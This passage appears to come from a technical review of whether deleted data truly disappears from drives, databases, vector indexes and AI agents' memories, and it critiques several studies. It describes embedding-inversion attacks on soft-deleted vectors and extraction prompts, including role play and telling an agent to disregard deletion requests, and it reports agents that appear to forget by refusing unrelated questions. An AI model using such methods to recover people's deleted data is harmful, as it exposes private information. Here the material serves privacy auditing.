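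Physical destruction can also fail. According to SNIA, a storage industry association, IEEE 2883 no longer approves shredding or pulverizing, because a piece of disk two millimetres square can contain large amounts of recoverable data. At a density of one terabit per square inch, such a piece would hold about 775 megabytes, far more than Alice's entire chat history. IEEE 2883 approves only melting and burning as methods of destruction. NIST still lists shredding and pulverizing but, according to BitRaser, only for the least sensitive data.

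### Checking the result

The guidelines divide the check into two steps. Verification means checking whether the operation completed successfully, and validation means judging whether the data are now inaccessible enough. If they are not, the organization has to repeat the process with another technique or a stronger method.

Verification and validation are both needed. If someone degausses an SSD, the degausser might run and report no errors, so the operation would pass verification, but it should fail validation because a magnetic field does not erase flash memory. BitRaser lists other reasons to reject a result, including untrained staff, unapproved tools, and parts of the drive that the computer can no longer access even though the drive appears to work normally.

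Validation is still largely a judgement about whether the owner chose the right method and carried it out properly. The guidelines do not require anyone to read samples of the drive after clearing or purging it, unless the organization's own rules do. The omission is understandable because ordinary read commands cannot reach the spare memory. On the drives Wei and colleagues examined, reading every available address would have covered only 80–94% of the flash. Finding no data at those addresses would rule out some mistakes but give little evidence about whether old pages remained.

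Without such a test, the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented the erase command correctly. Checking the status report would not catch the drive that reported success but erased nothing. NIST says the new guidelines address how to establish trust in manufacturers' implementations. An independent laboratory could test a model by dismantling a few sample drives, as Wei and colleagues did. This would be better evidence than a status message, but the results would apply to other drives only if they had the same controller software and behaved the same way. Wei and colleagues found differences between manufacturers and between versions of the same drive's software.

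After wiping a device, the organization should fill in a certificate of sanitization that records the device's manufacturer, model, serial number, source and type of medium. The certificate also records the wiping method and technique, the software tool and its version, and the verification method. The people responsible for verification and validation sign it, adding their names, positions and contact details, and the date and place.

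Such a certificate helps an investigator trace a particular drive and find out who wiped it, but it would be of limited use to Alice. It does not record whose data were on the drive, so she could not tell whether her code was ever there. She also could not tell from it whether the company had another copy on a drive it never wiped, and she would have to trust the people who signed it to be honest.

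### Destroying the key

Wiping a large drive can take hours, and a cloud customer cannot reach the physical drive. Cryptographic erasure avoids both problems. The system encrypts all data before storing it, and the owner later destroys the key. The encrypted data stays on the drive but is unreadable without the key. So are old copies in the spare memory, if the system encrypted them with the same key.

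If $M$ is Alice's message and $K$ is the key, the drive stores only the encrypted message, $C = E_K(M)$. Many systems also encrypt $K$ with a second key, $W$, and store $E_W(K)$. Destroying $W$ then makes both $K$ and the message unreadable, as long as no unencrypted copy of $K$ exists. An older US government definition of cryptographic erasure covered only destroying the key that encrypts the data. The current definition, in NIST's glossary, covers destroying any of the keys that protect the data, provided that this makes recovery infeasible.

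BitRaser's summary lists several conditions for relying on this method, including encryption with a security strength of at least 128 bits. An attacker who tested a trillion keys per second would need about $10^{19}$ years to try them all. An attacker is more likely to get in through a badly generated key or a software mistake. The encrypted text also remains on the drive, so it is protected only as long as nobody can break the encryption.

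Destroying an encryption key wipes a drive only if all the sensitive data was encrypted when it was written. Turning on encryption later does not encrypt old pages that the drive has already written. The Australian Signals Directorate, in its *Guidelines for media* (2026), prefers full-disk encryption to encrypting individual files, because the operating system may leave unencrypted copies of files in temporary locations. Destroying a file's key would not affect those copies.

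The owner must also destroy every copy of the key. The method may be unsuitable if someone has backed up the key, deposited it with a third party or stored it outside the device. DriveSavers mentions recovery keys for Microsoft's BitLocker encryption, which users can store in the cloud. Many organizations deliberately manage their keys outside the drive, and NIST has added guidance on when that may be acceptable.

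Finally, the device has to erase the key properly. A key stored on flash raises the same difficulty as Alice's door code, because the controller may write a new key to another page and leave the old one intact. A self-encrypting drive can have a special procedure for erasing the cells that contain its key, but the owner has to trust that the manufacturer designed it well. Wei and colleagues had seen three of seven drives fail at an ordinary erase command, and they thought it "unduly optimistic" to assume that manufacturers would always get this right.

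Wiping a drive by deleting its encryption key is also very difficult to check. One drive in the study deleted its key in under a second, but taking it apart would have revealed only encrypted data, which look random whether or not a copy of the key survives. The researchers describe a design called SAFE, in which the drive destroys the key and then erases every block. An examiner can then open the drive and confirm that the blocks are empty. This check confirms the erasure, and destroying the key first protects the data until the erasure is finished. However, SAFE wipes the whole drive rather than selected data.

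### One person's data on a shared drive

NIST's guidelines are for media "before disposal, reuse, or leaving the effective control of an organization", according to the final text quoted in *NIST finalizes updated media sanitization program guidance* (Beard, 2025). None of these is about to happen when Alice asks an assistant to forget her code, because the drives also hold other people's conversations and the service needs those drives all day.

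The guidelines discuss wiping part of a medium but favour wiping all of it, because a partial wipe is hard to verify. In a July 2025 draft, since replaced by the final text, Chandramouli and Hibbard gave the example of a data-centre drive shared by several customers. When one customer leaves and another takes over the space, the operator may wipe only that part, because the operator keeps the drive and the new customer can use only ordinary commands, which cannot reach old pages.

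That reasoning is sound if the threat is the next customer, but not if someone removes the drive or the operator decides to examine it. For Alice, an old page in the spare memory is probably less dangerous than a readable copy in a backup or a summary, because reading the page takes physical access or control of the drive's internal software. Still, a successful delete command does not prove to her that the record is gone from storage.

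For virtual storage such as a cloud service, BitRaser describes cryptographic erasure as the only viable method under the guidelines. Encrypting the whole drive with one key would protect Alice if a thief stole the drive, but the company could not destroy that key without losing every other user's data. To erase only Alice's data, it would need a separate key for each user. Even then, destroying Alice's key would erase everything she had told the assistant, so forgetting just the door code would require a separate key for that message.

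An AI service would find it hard to meet the conditions for such keys. The agent has to decrypt Alice's message to answer her, and the original key may not protect anything it then writes elsewhere. When Ameur and colleagues destroyed the keys to individual messages, secrets still leaked through the agent's own notes, which did not depend on those keys.

The standards for wiping media cover drives, partitions and files, but an agent's memory store usually keeps many records in one database file. When Alice's message is deleted from the database, its data may remain in that file because the drive never receives an instruction to erase it.

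## Deleted rows and vectors that stay in the database

SQLite is a small database program that developers build into phones, browsers and AI tools. It keeps a whole database in one file, divided into pages of 4,096 bytes by default. When an application deletes the row containing Alice's message, SQLite marks that part of the page as free. If the page has no other rows, SQLite adds it to the freelist, a list of pages it can reuse. Either way, the digits 74200 stay in the file until new data happens to overwrite them. Queries no longer return the row, but until then anyone who can read the raw file can still find it.

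A setting called `secure_delete` makes SQLite overwrite deleted content with zeros. According to SQLite's documentation, it is normally off because overwriting takes extra processor time and disk writes. An operator has to turn it on before the deletion or run the VACUUM command afterwards, which rebuilds the file without its unused space. A "fast" setting writes zeros only where this causes no extra disk traffic, so it cleans pages still in use but leaves old content on the freelist. If Alice's messages filled a whole page, they could survive there.

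The `secure_delete` setting covers only ordinary tables. SQLite's full-text search keeps a separate index of the words in each message, which would include 74200, and this index may retain traces even when the setting is on. Phoronix's *SQLite 3.42 Released With "Secure Delete" Command* reports that version 3.42 added a command to clean one such index.

Overwriting deleted data usually slows a database only slightly. Android's developers turned `secure_delete` on by default, and the Android Open Source Project's *enable secure_delete by default* describes the slowdown as "very small" unless an app deletes large items, but adds that old data may still survive on the underlying flash storage.

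### Logs and deletion markers

Many databases record each change in a write-ahead log before applying it, so that a crash cannot lose the change. In SQLite's version, new data go to a separate file until a step called a checkpoint merges them into the main one. PhotoStructure's *How to VACUUM SQLite in WAL Mode* explains that VACUUM, the command that rebuilds the database, also writes to the log first, and that the operator should run a checkpoint afterwards. Until then, the main file can still contain the deleted row.

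ChromaDB, a database for embeddings, keeps its own log in a table. Each row holds the embedding, the document and its metadata, according to the Chroma Cookbook's *Storage Layout*, so the log is a second copy of Alice's note. The Chroma Cookbook's *Write-ahead Log (WAL) Pruning* says that version 0.4.22 kept this log forever. Version 0.5.6 introduced automatic pruning, but Chroma tells owners of older databases to vacuum them once to enable it. Chroma's *Vacuum* says vacuuming is unnecessary in most other cases, but that advice is about disk space. Pruning deletes rows from an SQLite table, so the pruned text could still be in free pages.

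Databases that run on several machines often delete a record by writing a marker, called a tombstone, that hides it. If they just dropped the record, a machine that was offline at the time would still have it and could copy it back to the others. DataStax's *Deletes and tombstones* describes a grace period in which every machine should receive the marker. After that, the database drops the marker during compaction, when it rewrites its data files. A machine that stays offline longer than the grace period misses the marker. When it returns, the other machines treat its copy of the record as a write they missed and restore it, so a record could pass a deletion test and reappear days later. DataStax calls these records zombies.

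### Why search indexes keep deleted vectors

Most vector databases use a graph to search, because comparing a question's embedding with every stored embedding, or vector, would be slow. The graph is usually a hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW), in which each vector is a node with links to some of its near neighbours. The bottom layer contains every node, and each higher layer contains a random subset of the layer below, as *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) describes. A search starts at the top layer, follows links towards the question's embedding, and moves down a layer when it can get no closer.

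Removing a node breaks the routes that ran through it. If the note about the door code connected notes about the dog walker with notes about the building, some searches might no longer get from one group to the other. To repair the gap, the database has to find every node that linked to the deleted one. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in *MERIT* that this search takes time because each node stores only its outgoing links. Storing incoming links as well would double the amount of link data. On one large collection, they found that three existing methods took 2.2, 3.0 and 14 times as long to delete a vector as to insert one.

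*Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* proves that if the database links all the deleted node's neighbours to one another, searches work exactly as they did before the deletion. But a node with 32 neighbours could need 496 such links.

Most systems use soft deletion instead of removing a vector immediately. They mark its node as deleted and leave it out of the results, but searches still pass through it. *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024) describes how a new vector can later replace the marked node in the original HNSW method. Otherwise, the old vector stays until the system removes it, often on a fixed schedule. *When to Repair a Graph ANN Index* (2026) quotes the engineers' rule of thumb as "rebuild every X%".

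A deleted vector can stay in the database for a long time. According to Qdrant's *Optimizer*, Qdrant divides its vectors into segments and rebuilds a segment once the share of deleted vectors passes a threshold, which is 20% in the example settings. In a segment of 100,000 notes, Alice's deleted note might stay until 20,000 others are deleted, unless Qdrant rebuilds the segment sooner for another reason. Weaviate, another vector database, cleans up every 300 seconds by default, according to Weaviate's *Vector index*.

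The new method by Wu and colleagues removes a node in about the time it takes to insert one. If databases adopt it, speed will be a weaker reason to leave deleted nodes in the graph. To remove the vector from storage, an operator would still have to overwrite its bytes.

### Recovering text from deleted vectors

Software can often turn a leftover vector back into text. An inversion model called Vec2Text guesses the text, computes the guess's embedding and compares it with the leftover vector. It then revises the guess to bring the two closer, and repeats.

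*Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works on vectors that a database has supposedly deleted. It assumed an attacker who can read the stored files, such as an employee or someone with a leaked backup. The researchers stored embeddings of 5,000 short Wikipedia excerpts in each of three systems, then soft-deleted 10% of the embeddings.

In ChromaDB, the deleted records disappeared from query results, but the database took up as much disk space as before. The researchers recovered practically identical copies of all 500 deleted vectors from the index.

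They also recovered all the vectors from FAISS, a search library, but this is weaker evidence of a failed deletion. The FAISS index they used doesn't support deletion and returns an error if a program attempts it, so the researchers chose 500 vectors to treat as deleted. An application built on this index would have to keep its own list of deleted records or rebuild the index without them.

They had no direct evidence that Weaviate kept the vectors. Its file format prevented them from extracting any, so they inferred that the vectors remained because the database grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion. New log entries and deletion markers could explain that growth whether or not the vectors were still there. Disk size is also weak evidence after a cleanup. In *Disk usage for weaviate and tombstone cleanup*, a user posted a log in which Weaviate had cleared 162,375 markers, yet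 disk usage had not fallen. A reply in *Storage Size Not Reducing After Deleting Content Chunks in Weaviate* confirms that clearing every marker does not free the space immediately.

The researchers could reconstruct much more text from some types of record than from others. They measured the overlap between the reconstructed and original text using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

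| Deleted records | ROUGE-L | Details recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 500 Wikipedia excerpts | 0.207 | Not counted separately |
| 98 biographies of living people | 0.185 | 46.4% of places, 44.7% of affiliations, 25.5% of names, 6.2% of organizations |
| 1,000 invented clinical records | 0.085 | 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses, 3.4% of drugs, no dates of birth or record numbers |
| 100 real intensive-care notes | About 0.005 | Almost nothing |

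Chakraborttii and colleagues tested Wikipedia vectors with so much noise added that they no longer resembled the originals. The model still got an overlap score of about 0.073, because it produced fluent, generic sentences that shared some words with the real ones. Generic wording could therefore account for about a third of the 0.207 score.

The names are more convincing. To check whether they came from similar records still in the database, the researchers examined 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere else in it. The model recovered at least one of these details from nine of the records. But it had learned from Wikipedia-style text, and details about people with Wikipedia biographies are easier to guess than details about a private person like Alice's building manager. As a control for the invented patients, the researchers ran the model on 200 vectors of random noise.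 It often produced a name but never a correct surname.

The poor result on the intensive-care notes, which are full of doctors' shorthand, is not reliable evidence that they are safe. The score rose to 0.232 on the records retained for that test after the model was trained further on medical text and searched for words differently. The vectors were equally intact in both cases, so an attacker who keeps a copy can wait for a better model.

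Chakraborttii and colleagues also claim that an attacker does not need to know the victim's embedding model, because three other models judged the reconstructed texts to be close in meaning to the originals. This shows that the reconstructions were good, but not that the attack works on vectors from those models. When they tried the attack on embeddings from OpenAI, the score was only 0.020, which they attribute to a mismatch between the models. An attacker who doesn't know the embedding model would probably do much worse than the main results suggest.

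Alice's code might be hard to reconstruct this way, because the model recovered none of the dates of birth or record numbers. But an attacker who can guess the rest of the sentence only has to recognize the right number, as in the decoy test by Ameur and colleagues.

An attacker can identify the person in a photograph from its soft-deleted embedding, without reconstructing the image. Chakraborttii and colleagues soft-deleted the embeddings of some faces from a set of 4,324 pictures of 158 people. A simple classifier compared them with the remaining embeddings and identified the right person 99% of the time. This works only if the attacker has other labelled pictures of the same person.

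The paper's legal argument is less reliable than its experiments. It cites guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU privacy regulators, as requiring erasure to be "verifiable and irreversible" and to extend to backups. The EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) contain no such requirement. They cover only requests to remove links from the results of a search for someone's name. According to the guidelines, this removal normally leaves the data in the search engine's index and cache, and full erasure is necessary only in exceptional cases.

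### A new key after each deletion

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose making leftover vectors useless through epoch key rotation, a form of cryptographic erasure. The operator stores each user's current key separately from the index. When a user asks for a deletion, the system encrypts that user's vectors with the key, destroys the key and creates a new one for later data. An epoch is the period during which one key is current.

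In their test, the inversion model recovered nothing from 500 encrypted vectors, and encrypting them took 2.5 milliseconds. The researchers also prove that recovering meaning from an encrypted vector would require breaking the AES cipher, so better inversion models would not help. But the encrypted vectors stay in the graph as noise, and searches found 90.4% of the correct results, compared with 100% under soft deletion.

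The scheme encrypts the vectors only when the user asks for deletion, so destroying the key does not affect copies made before then in a flash drive's spare memory, ChromaDB's log or backups.

The researchers acknowledge that vectors an attacker copied before the key change can still be turned into text. But their comparison of methods counts this weakness only against a full rebuild of the index, which it lists as offering no protection because an attacker might have copied the old index first. The same attacker would defeat epoch keys, so the comparison shows that changing keys is faster than rebuilding, but not that it is safer.

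As specified, the scheme encrypts all of Alice's vectors with one key, so it has the usual drawback of a single key per user. It also encrypts only vectors, so the text of derived memories would need other protection, such as keys tied to lineage.

Destroying the key can fail for the same reason that deleting Alice's message did. Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that a key deleted from an SQLite database in the ordinary way can survive in a free page, and anyone who found it could decrypt every vector from that epoch. They didn't test this, but SQLite's documentation supports the warning, since `secure_delete` is normally off. They recommend keeping keys in separate secure hardware or overwriting them with zeros before deletion. Their own version runs as ordinary software, so an attacker with full control of the machine could also copy a key from working memory before the system destroys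 it. The scheme produces a signed record of each deletion, but the signature comes from the same operator who is responsible for the deletion.

### Can search results reveal a deleted record?

Reading index files requires access that Alice doesn't have. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of a deleted record using only ordinary searches. They were concerned that adding a record to an HNSW graph changes the links around it, and that removing the record may not restore those links. Their standard, semantic erasure, applies the counterfactual meaning of forgetting to search results.

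The researchers first checked that deleted records stopped appearing in search results, and in 270 trials across five database systems, the deleted record never appeared among the top 40. They then put 500 invented personal records into ChromaDB and found a query that ranked a chosen record first. They ran the query before and after deleting that record, averaging the five embeddings returned each time. The distance between the two averages, which they call drift, had a median of 0.1522. When they instead deleted a similar record from outside the top five, the median was 0.0412. Deleting the top-ranked record caused more drift in 53 of 54 paired trials.

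Mukkuzhi and colleagues conclude that the deleted record still influences the results. But drift compares the results before and after deletion, and those would differ even if the deletion were perfect. Suppose the first search returns the target $x$ and four other records, $n_1$ to $n_4$. After the deletion, the next-best record, $n_5$, takes the free place. The difference between the averages is then

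$$\frac{x+n_1+n_2+n_3+n_4}{5}-\frac{n_1+n_2+n_3+n_4+n_5}{5}=\frac{x-n_5}{5}$$

The drift is one fifth of the distance between the deleted record and its replacement. A drift of 0.1522 corresponds to a distance of about 0.76, or a cosine similarity of about 0.71, which is plausible for two related records. A database that had never contained $x$ would also return $n_1$ to $n_5$, so there is no residue in this example.

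The comparison with a similar record does not solve the problem. The researchers chose that record from outside the top five, so deleting it opens no place for a replacement, and an exact search would return the same five records as before. This makes the drift of 0.0412 harder to explain. It may come from changes in the route the approximate search takes.

The strongest evidence against their interpretation is their own attempted remedy. They rebuilt the whole index from the surviving records, and the drift stayed at exactly 0.1522. The rebuilt index never contained the target, so its layout cannot retain any trace of it, despite their argument that a rebuild cannot restore the layout the index would have had without the target. If drift measured residue, the rebuild should have removed the drift.

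They also report that restoring the old links around a deleted record cut the drift to 0.0012. This is hard to reconcile with their definition, because if the deleted record stays out of the results, its replacement would have to be almost identical to it for the average to move so little. They may have used a different baseline for this test.

The experiment does show that someone who saved earlier results can notice that a record is gone. With five queries, the researchers detected a deletion 61.1% of the time. This could be a privacy problem if, for example, a former employee notices that a patient's record has disappeared from a clinic's system. But the attacker must already know or suspect that the deletion took place, and must have searched before it, because nobody can calculate the drift from the current results alone.

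A deleted record could still leave a trace in the graph. Each node can hold only a limited number of links, so a neighbour may have dropped a link to make room for Alice's note and not regained it after the note was deleted. Chakraborttii and colleagues came closer to testing this by comparing a soft-deleted FAISS index with one from which they had removed the records. For queries close to the deleted vectors, 95% of the result lists differed. But some or all of those differences could have arisen because the deleted records had taken up places in the soft-deleted index's lists.

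A tester could isolate a trace by building two indexes from the same records in the same order, adding one extra record to the first and then deleting it. Any consistent difference between their results would come from adding and deleting that record. Because HNSW assigns nodes to layers at random, the tester would have to repeat the comparison many times. Mukkuzhi and colleagues could have done this with their local index. A customer of a cloud database could also do it with two collections of invented records, without access to the provider's files.

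## Questioning an agent after it has deleted a memory

In a behavioural audit, the auditor gives an agent a secret in a message, lets it write its usual notes, deletes the message and then asks for the secret. The auditor needs no access to the operator's systems. A correct answer is strong evidence that the secret survived the deletion. A failure to answer is much harder to interpret, because an agent can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with deletion.

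### Matched agents

For AfterDeleteBench, Saleh and colleagues invented 200 user profiles, each with a secret code, and ran a pair of matched agents for each profile. The exposed agent received a message containing the code, while the clean agent received a neutral message instead. Both agents combined their stored messages into a summary and then deleted the message in question. The auditor asked both for the code and counted only exact answers. If $\mathrm{Rec}_{\text{forget}}$ is the share of codes recovered from exposed agents and $\mathrm{Rec}_{\text{clean}}$ the share recovered from clean ones, the effect of the deleted message is

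$$\Delta\mathrm{Rec} = \mathrm{Rec}_{\text{forget}} - \mathrm{Rec}_{\text{clean}}$$

With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a single direct question produced a gap of 0.680. On another 200 profiles with unfamiliar kinds of code and wording, the gap was 0.640. The clean agents produced none of the codes. When the agents stored separate messages without writing a summary, the auditor recovered nothing after deletion, so the leak came from the summary.

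Deletion left the summary untouched, and the model had all of it in its context when it answered, so the recovery rate of 0.680 does not mean that deletion removed a third of the codes. The model recovered none of the 50 codes that were split across separate messages, which account for most of the 64 failures. It recovered 136 of the other 150, or 91%.

Another experiment showed that a secret can still be recovered after it is split into pieces. The researchers used codes made of a region, a word and a number, stored the three parts as separate labelled notes, and included a public rule for joining them. No complete code remained in any of the 1,248 memories they checked, but one question still recovered between 61.5% and 99.0% of the codes, depending on the model and the set of profiles. In one comparison, Qwen recovered more codes from the separate parts (81.7%) than from a memory that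 contained the whole code (53.8%), so the result depends heavily on how the memory is worded.

When the researchers left out the number, no model could give a complete code. But the replies still contained the region in 69 to 104 of 104 cases, depending on the model and profiles. An audit that counted only complete codes would have reported no leak.

The researchers also tried replacing every summary whose recorded sources included the deleted message with one rebuilt from the surviving messages. Recovery fell to zero in every setting where the audit had previously recovered something, which confirms that the summaries were the source of the leak. However, this method relied on the benchmark's complete record of which messages went into each summary, and a real agent may lack such a record.

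Asking more questions made little difference. Auditors could ask up to ten, and some chose them with a strategy trained by reinforcement learning. But 3,081 of the 3,088 successful recoveries came from the first question. The best fixed script raised the gap only to 0.735 on the original profiles and 0.745 on the unfamiliar ones. Follow-up questions may matter more when the agent has to search for the information instead of having its whole memory in context.

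Questioning can also put a secret back into memory. In one test, Qwen gave the code in a new session in 64 of 76 cases when the auditor had not saved the recovered answer, and in all 76 when the auditor had. A filter that blocked saving prevented the increase but did not affect the existing summary. An auditor should therefore test a copy of the agent, or at least stop it from saving the exchange.

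The two-thirds recovery rate is not an estimate for commercial assistants, because the secrets were artificial codes, the models were small, and the summaries joined the stored messages word for word. A summary written by a language model might omit the code, and a larger model might be better at finding it or more likely to refuse to reveal it.

### A score of zero with the secret in the reply

In the test described earlier, about three-quarters of the replies from Mistral and Phi-3 contained the secret, but both models scored zero because the instructions asked for the answer in one field and the scoring program read another. After Saleh and colleagues changed the instructions to match the program, the official recovery rates rose to 72.1% for Mistral and 75.0% for Phi-3.

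The raw replies were not kept from an earlier experiment in which both models also scored zero, so nobody can now tell whether the same error affected those scores.

A faulty scoring program can reverse a result, making it look as if saving a secret to memory helps an agent forget it. With matching instructions, saving the recovered code made Qwen more likely to give it later. But when the instructions were mismatched, saving the code appeared to reduce later recovery from 72 to 55 of 76 cases, although all 76 replies contained the code both times.

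If a company reports that its agent passed a deletion test, an auditor should ask for the agent's raw replies. Searching them for the planted secret would have exposed this error immediately, although it would miss a paraphrase. This check is at least as important when a company reports no leaks as when it reports one, because testers have less reason to investigate a result they wanted.

### Notes written by a language model

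In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more realistic notes. They planted codes such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829 in long chat histories, which the agent stored as the original messages, a list of key personal facts, or a one-sentence summary of each session. With Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, they extracted 73% of the codes from the original messages but 29% from the key facts, because the model had often left the code out of the list.

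The researchers then tested deletion on 50 histories. When the agent kept notes of key facts, deleting only the original messages left the codes recoverable in 21% of cases with Gemma and 22% with GPT-4o-mini. These rates were about the same as with no deletion, so deleting the messages had removed almost none of the codes that had reached the notes. The rates were low only because most of the codes had never reached the notes.

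Recovery fell to zero when the researchers rewrote the notes from cleaned messages, removed the code from every note, or replaced it with "[REDACTED]". With 50 histories, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8%. Removing or replacing the code also made the test easy to pass, because the test looked for exactly that string. Both the deletion and the test would have missed a paraphrase of an ordinary fact.

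Testing with artificial codes probably makes summaries look safer than they are. When Gemma switched from original messages to one-sentence summaries, its recall of facts that depend on exact wording fell from about 40% to 32%, while its recall of facts that can be paraphrased barely changed, from 44% to 43%. An account of a divorce or an illness may therefore be more likely than a door code to survive in the agent's notes.

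### Asking the agent to forget

In both studies, the researchers deleted the original message themselves. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, instead tested whether an agent acts on a user's request, made in conversation, to forget something. Their benchmark, BEMULA, has 50 invented users, conversations of about 100 to 3,500 turns, and 135 requests to forget. One user writes, "Please forget that I had a routine physical examination in December 2024." Other users ask the agent to forget several facts at once, everything about their finances, events from a certain month, or a conclusion it could draw from other facts. Some ask it to replace an old preference with a new one.

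Each conversation also has a control version, with small talk in place of the forget request. Five sets of questions test whether the agent:

- remembers the fact in the control version;
- reports the fact as unavailable after the request;
- still knows unrelated facts;
- can learn similar facts later;
- resists attempts to extract the deleted fact, such as role play or a yes-or-no guess.

An agent gets no credit for forgetting a fact that it failed to remember in the control version.

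The researchers tested six memory systems, along with models that had the entire conversation in their context. No combination passed more than 1.5% of the requests, or two out of 135, and most passed none. The pass mark is strict. Each request has about 12 questions of its own, and the agent must also answer three questions about unrelated facts correctly. A system that got each of these 15 questions right 90% of the time, independently, would pass only about a fifth of the requests. But the scores on the separate sets of questions were also poor. These are the results with GPT-5.6-Luna as the language model:

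| Memory system | What it can do with a forget request | Forgot the requested fact | Kept unrelated facts | Resisted extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Store it like any other message | 14.7% | 67.3% | 12.9% |
| Mem0 | Delete or update entries, if its own processing decides to | 8.5% | 80.0% | 4.7% |
| A-MEM | Rewrite related notes | 33.0% | 59.3% | 24.7% |
| LangMem | Delete notes that it retrieves while processing the request | 37.9% | 20.0% | 25.6% |
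| LightMem | Add an entry, with updates only offline | 17.9% | 88.0% | 18.0% |
| SimpleMem | Summarize it without editing earlier notes | 16.1% | 82.7% | 18.7% |
| None (whole conversation in context) | Follow it as an instruction | 26.8% | 73.3% | 27.6% |

Most of these systems cannot delete a memory when a user asks them to forget it. Naive RAG, which searches stored messages for relevant text, saves the request as another message. If Alice wrote "Forget that my door code is 74200", the system would store a new copy of the code. Mem0 can delete entries, but its failed answers usually contained the details the user wanted forgotten.

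The 1.5% comes from a test of whether the system would understand a request to forget and act on it by itself, not whether a delete button works. Xie and colleagues deliberately avoided calling any delete function, though they did switch on LangMem's deletion feature, which is off by default. The conversations were synthetic, and a language model graded the answers, although it agreed with a human on 98 of 100 sampled items. The results are most relevant to an agent whose user types "forget that" and assumes from the reply that the agent has acted.

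### Refusing, overwriting and deleting

An agent can stop giving an answer without deleting anything. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agent that had the whole conversation in its context scored 53.6% for forgetting, higher than any of the memory systems. But it failed 81 of the 150 questions about unrelated facts, 66 of them by replying that it didn't have the information. So its forgetting score came partly from a general unwillingness to answer.

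Whether an agent refuses can also depend on the wording of the question. An agent running GPT-5.6-Luna with the whole conversation in context resisted 36.4% of yes-or-no guesses but only 9.7% of prompts that told it to disregard earlier deletion requests. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini refused every request to print its memory for debugging. In a comparison on 100 histories, direct questions recovered 66% of the codes from the same kind of memory. An auditor who used only the debugging requests would have found no leaks.

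Overwriting a memory changes the agent's answer but may leave the old information in place. One BEMULA user liked Thai, Mexican and vegetarian restaurants and later asked the agent to remember only Italian ones. With the two stronger language models, every system gave the new value in at least 61.9% of such cases. But attempts to extract the old value failed at most 30.5% of the time on any system.

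Some memory systems keep old versions deliberately. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one called Kumiho, which saves every revision and tags the current one. This helps an auditor reconstruct what the agent once believed, but if Alice changed her code, the old code would remain stored. Another common design gradually lowers the search rank of unused records. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that such a record is still stored, and the right question can retrieve it.

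Actual deletion can also remove facts that nobody asked the system to forget. With GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem deleted several such facts, including a user's street address, and scored only 20.0% on unrelated facts. Poor storage may explain part of that low score, since LangMem answered only 50.4% of questions about the target facts even when the conversation contained no forget request. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, LangMem kept 74.0% of unrelated facts and forgot 40.6% of the requested ones. The choice of language model can therefore matter as much as the choice of memory system.

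Comparing the agent with one that never stored the information helps, but the auditor also has to check that both answer correctly, because matching wrong answers are weak evidence that deletion worked. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) compares an assistant after deletion with one rebuilt without the deleted record. Their answers matched exactly in 77 of 96 conversation histories. However, the assistant answered only 44 of 96 questions correctly about facts it was supposed to keep, compared with 46 before deletion. In one history, it gave the same wrong answer to the question about the deleted fact whether or not the record was there.

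### Commercial assistants after deletion

Jarin and colleagues tested deletion in commercial assistants. They deleted the chat history and saved memory of invented users, waited 48 hours, and asked about the users' details again. On average, ChatGPT disclosed the requested detail in 17.8% of answers, Replika in 15.4%, Copilot in 10.4%, Gemini in 3.7% and Claude in 2.1%. The leaked details included illnesses, drug use and family conflicts.

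Direct questions drew details out of ChatGPT 27–28% of the time, compared with 6–10% for adversarial prompts. For Replika, the two approaches worked about equally well.

These percentages are weaker evidence than the gaps in AfterDeleteBench. Jarin and colleagues relied on unusual values to rule out guessing, rather than comparing each account with a matched account that never received the details. An assistant could guess some details, such as a diet or relationship status, without remembering them. The researchers tested each assistant with only two invented users, on free accounts. The 48-hour wait was much shorter than the 30 days that OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves for permanent deletion. The experiment suggests that deleted information can still influence answers after two days, but it doesn't show whether it would after a month.

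### Where a correct answer comes from

A correct answer after deletion could come from the agent's memory, a tool or the model's weights. An auditor who controls the system can switch these off one at a time.

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, did this with a model trained to look facts up in a database instead of learning them. They asked each question with the database intact, then with the relevant entry deleted, and finally with the entry deleted and lookups switched off. For a fact $f$ with answer $o$, let $Y_{\text{on}}(f)$ and $Y_{\text{off}}(f)$ be the model's answers after deletion, with lookups on and off. They recorded

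$$L(f)=\mathbf{1}[Y_{\text{off}}(f)=o]$$

$$R(f)=\mathbf{1}[Y_{\text{on}}(f)=o \text{ and } Y_{\text{off}}(f)\ne o]$$

$L$ counts answers the model can give from its weights alone, and $R$ counts those it can give only with the remaining database.

Across 12,228 deletions, the weights supplied the answer 0.11% of the time. The remaining database was a larger source. The model still gave 0.7% of the deleted answers with the original database, and 13.6% with a version to which the researchers had added related entries. For example, after they deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, the model gave the deleted answer by retrieving another entry that listed the city as the seat of the US government.

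The 13.6% is more serious than it looks because the model answered only about a third of the questions correctly before deletion, so it kept roughly two-fifths of its accuracy. This was more likely to happen because the test databases were small and the software returned the closest entry even when the match was poor. Raeesi and Roed also tested only one model, with 382 million parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger systems.

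As with Alice's two messages, the system meets the counterfactual standard for the deleted entry, but it fails if the user wanted the answer itself to be unavailable.

In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with information in the weights. They took models trained on questions and answers about 200 invented authors and applied three unlearning methods to remove ten of the authors. They then connected the models to a Mem0 memory store and a search tool. They scored each answer by its word overlap with the correct one.

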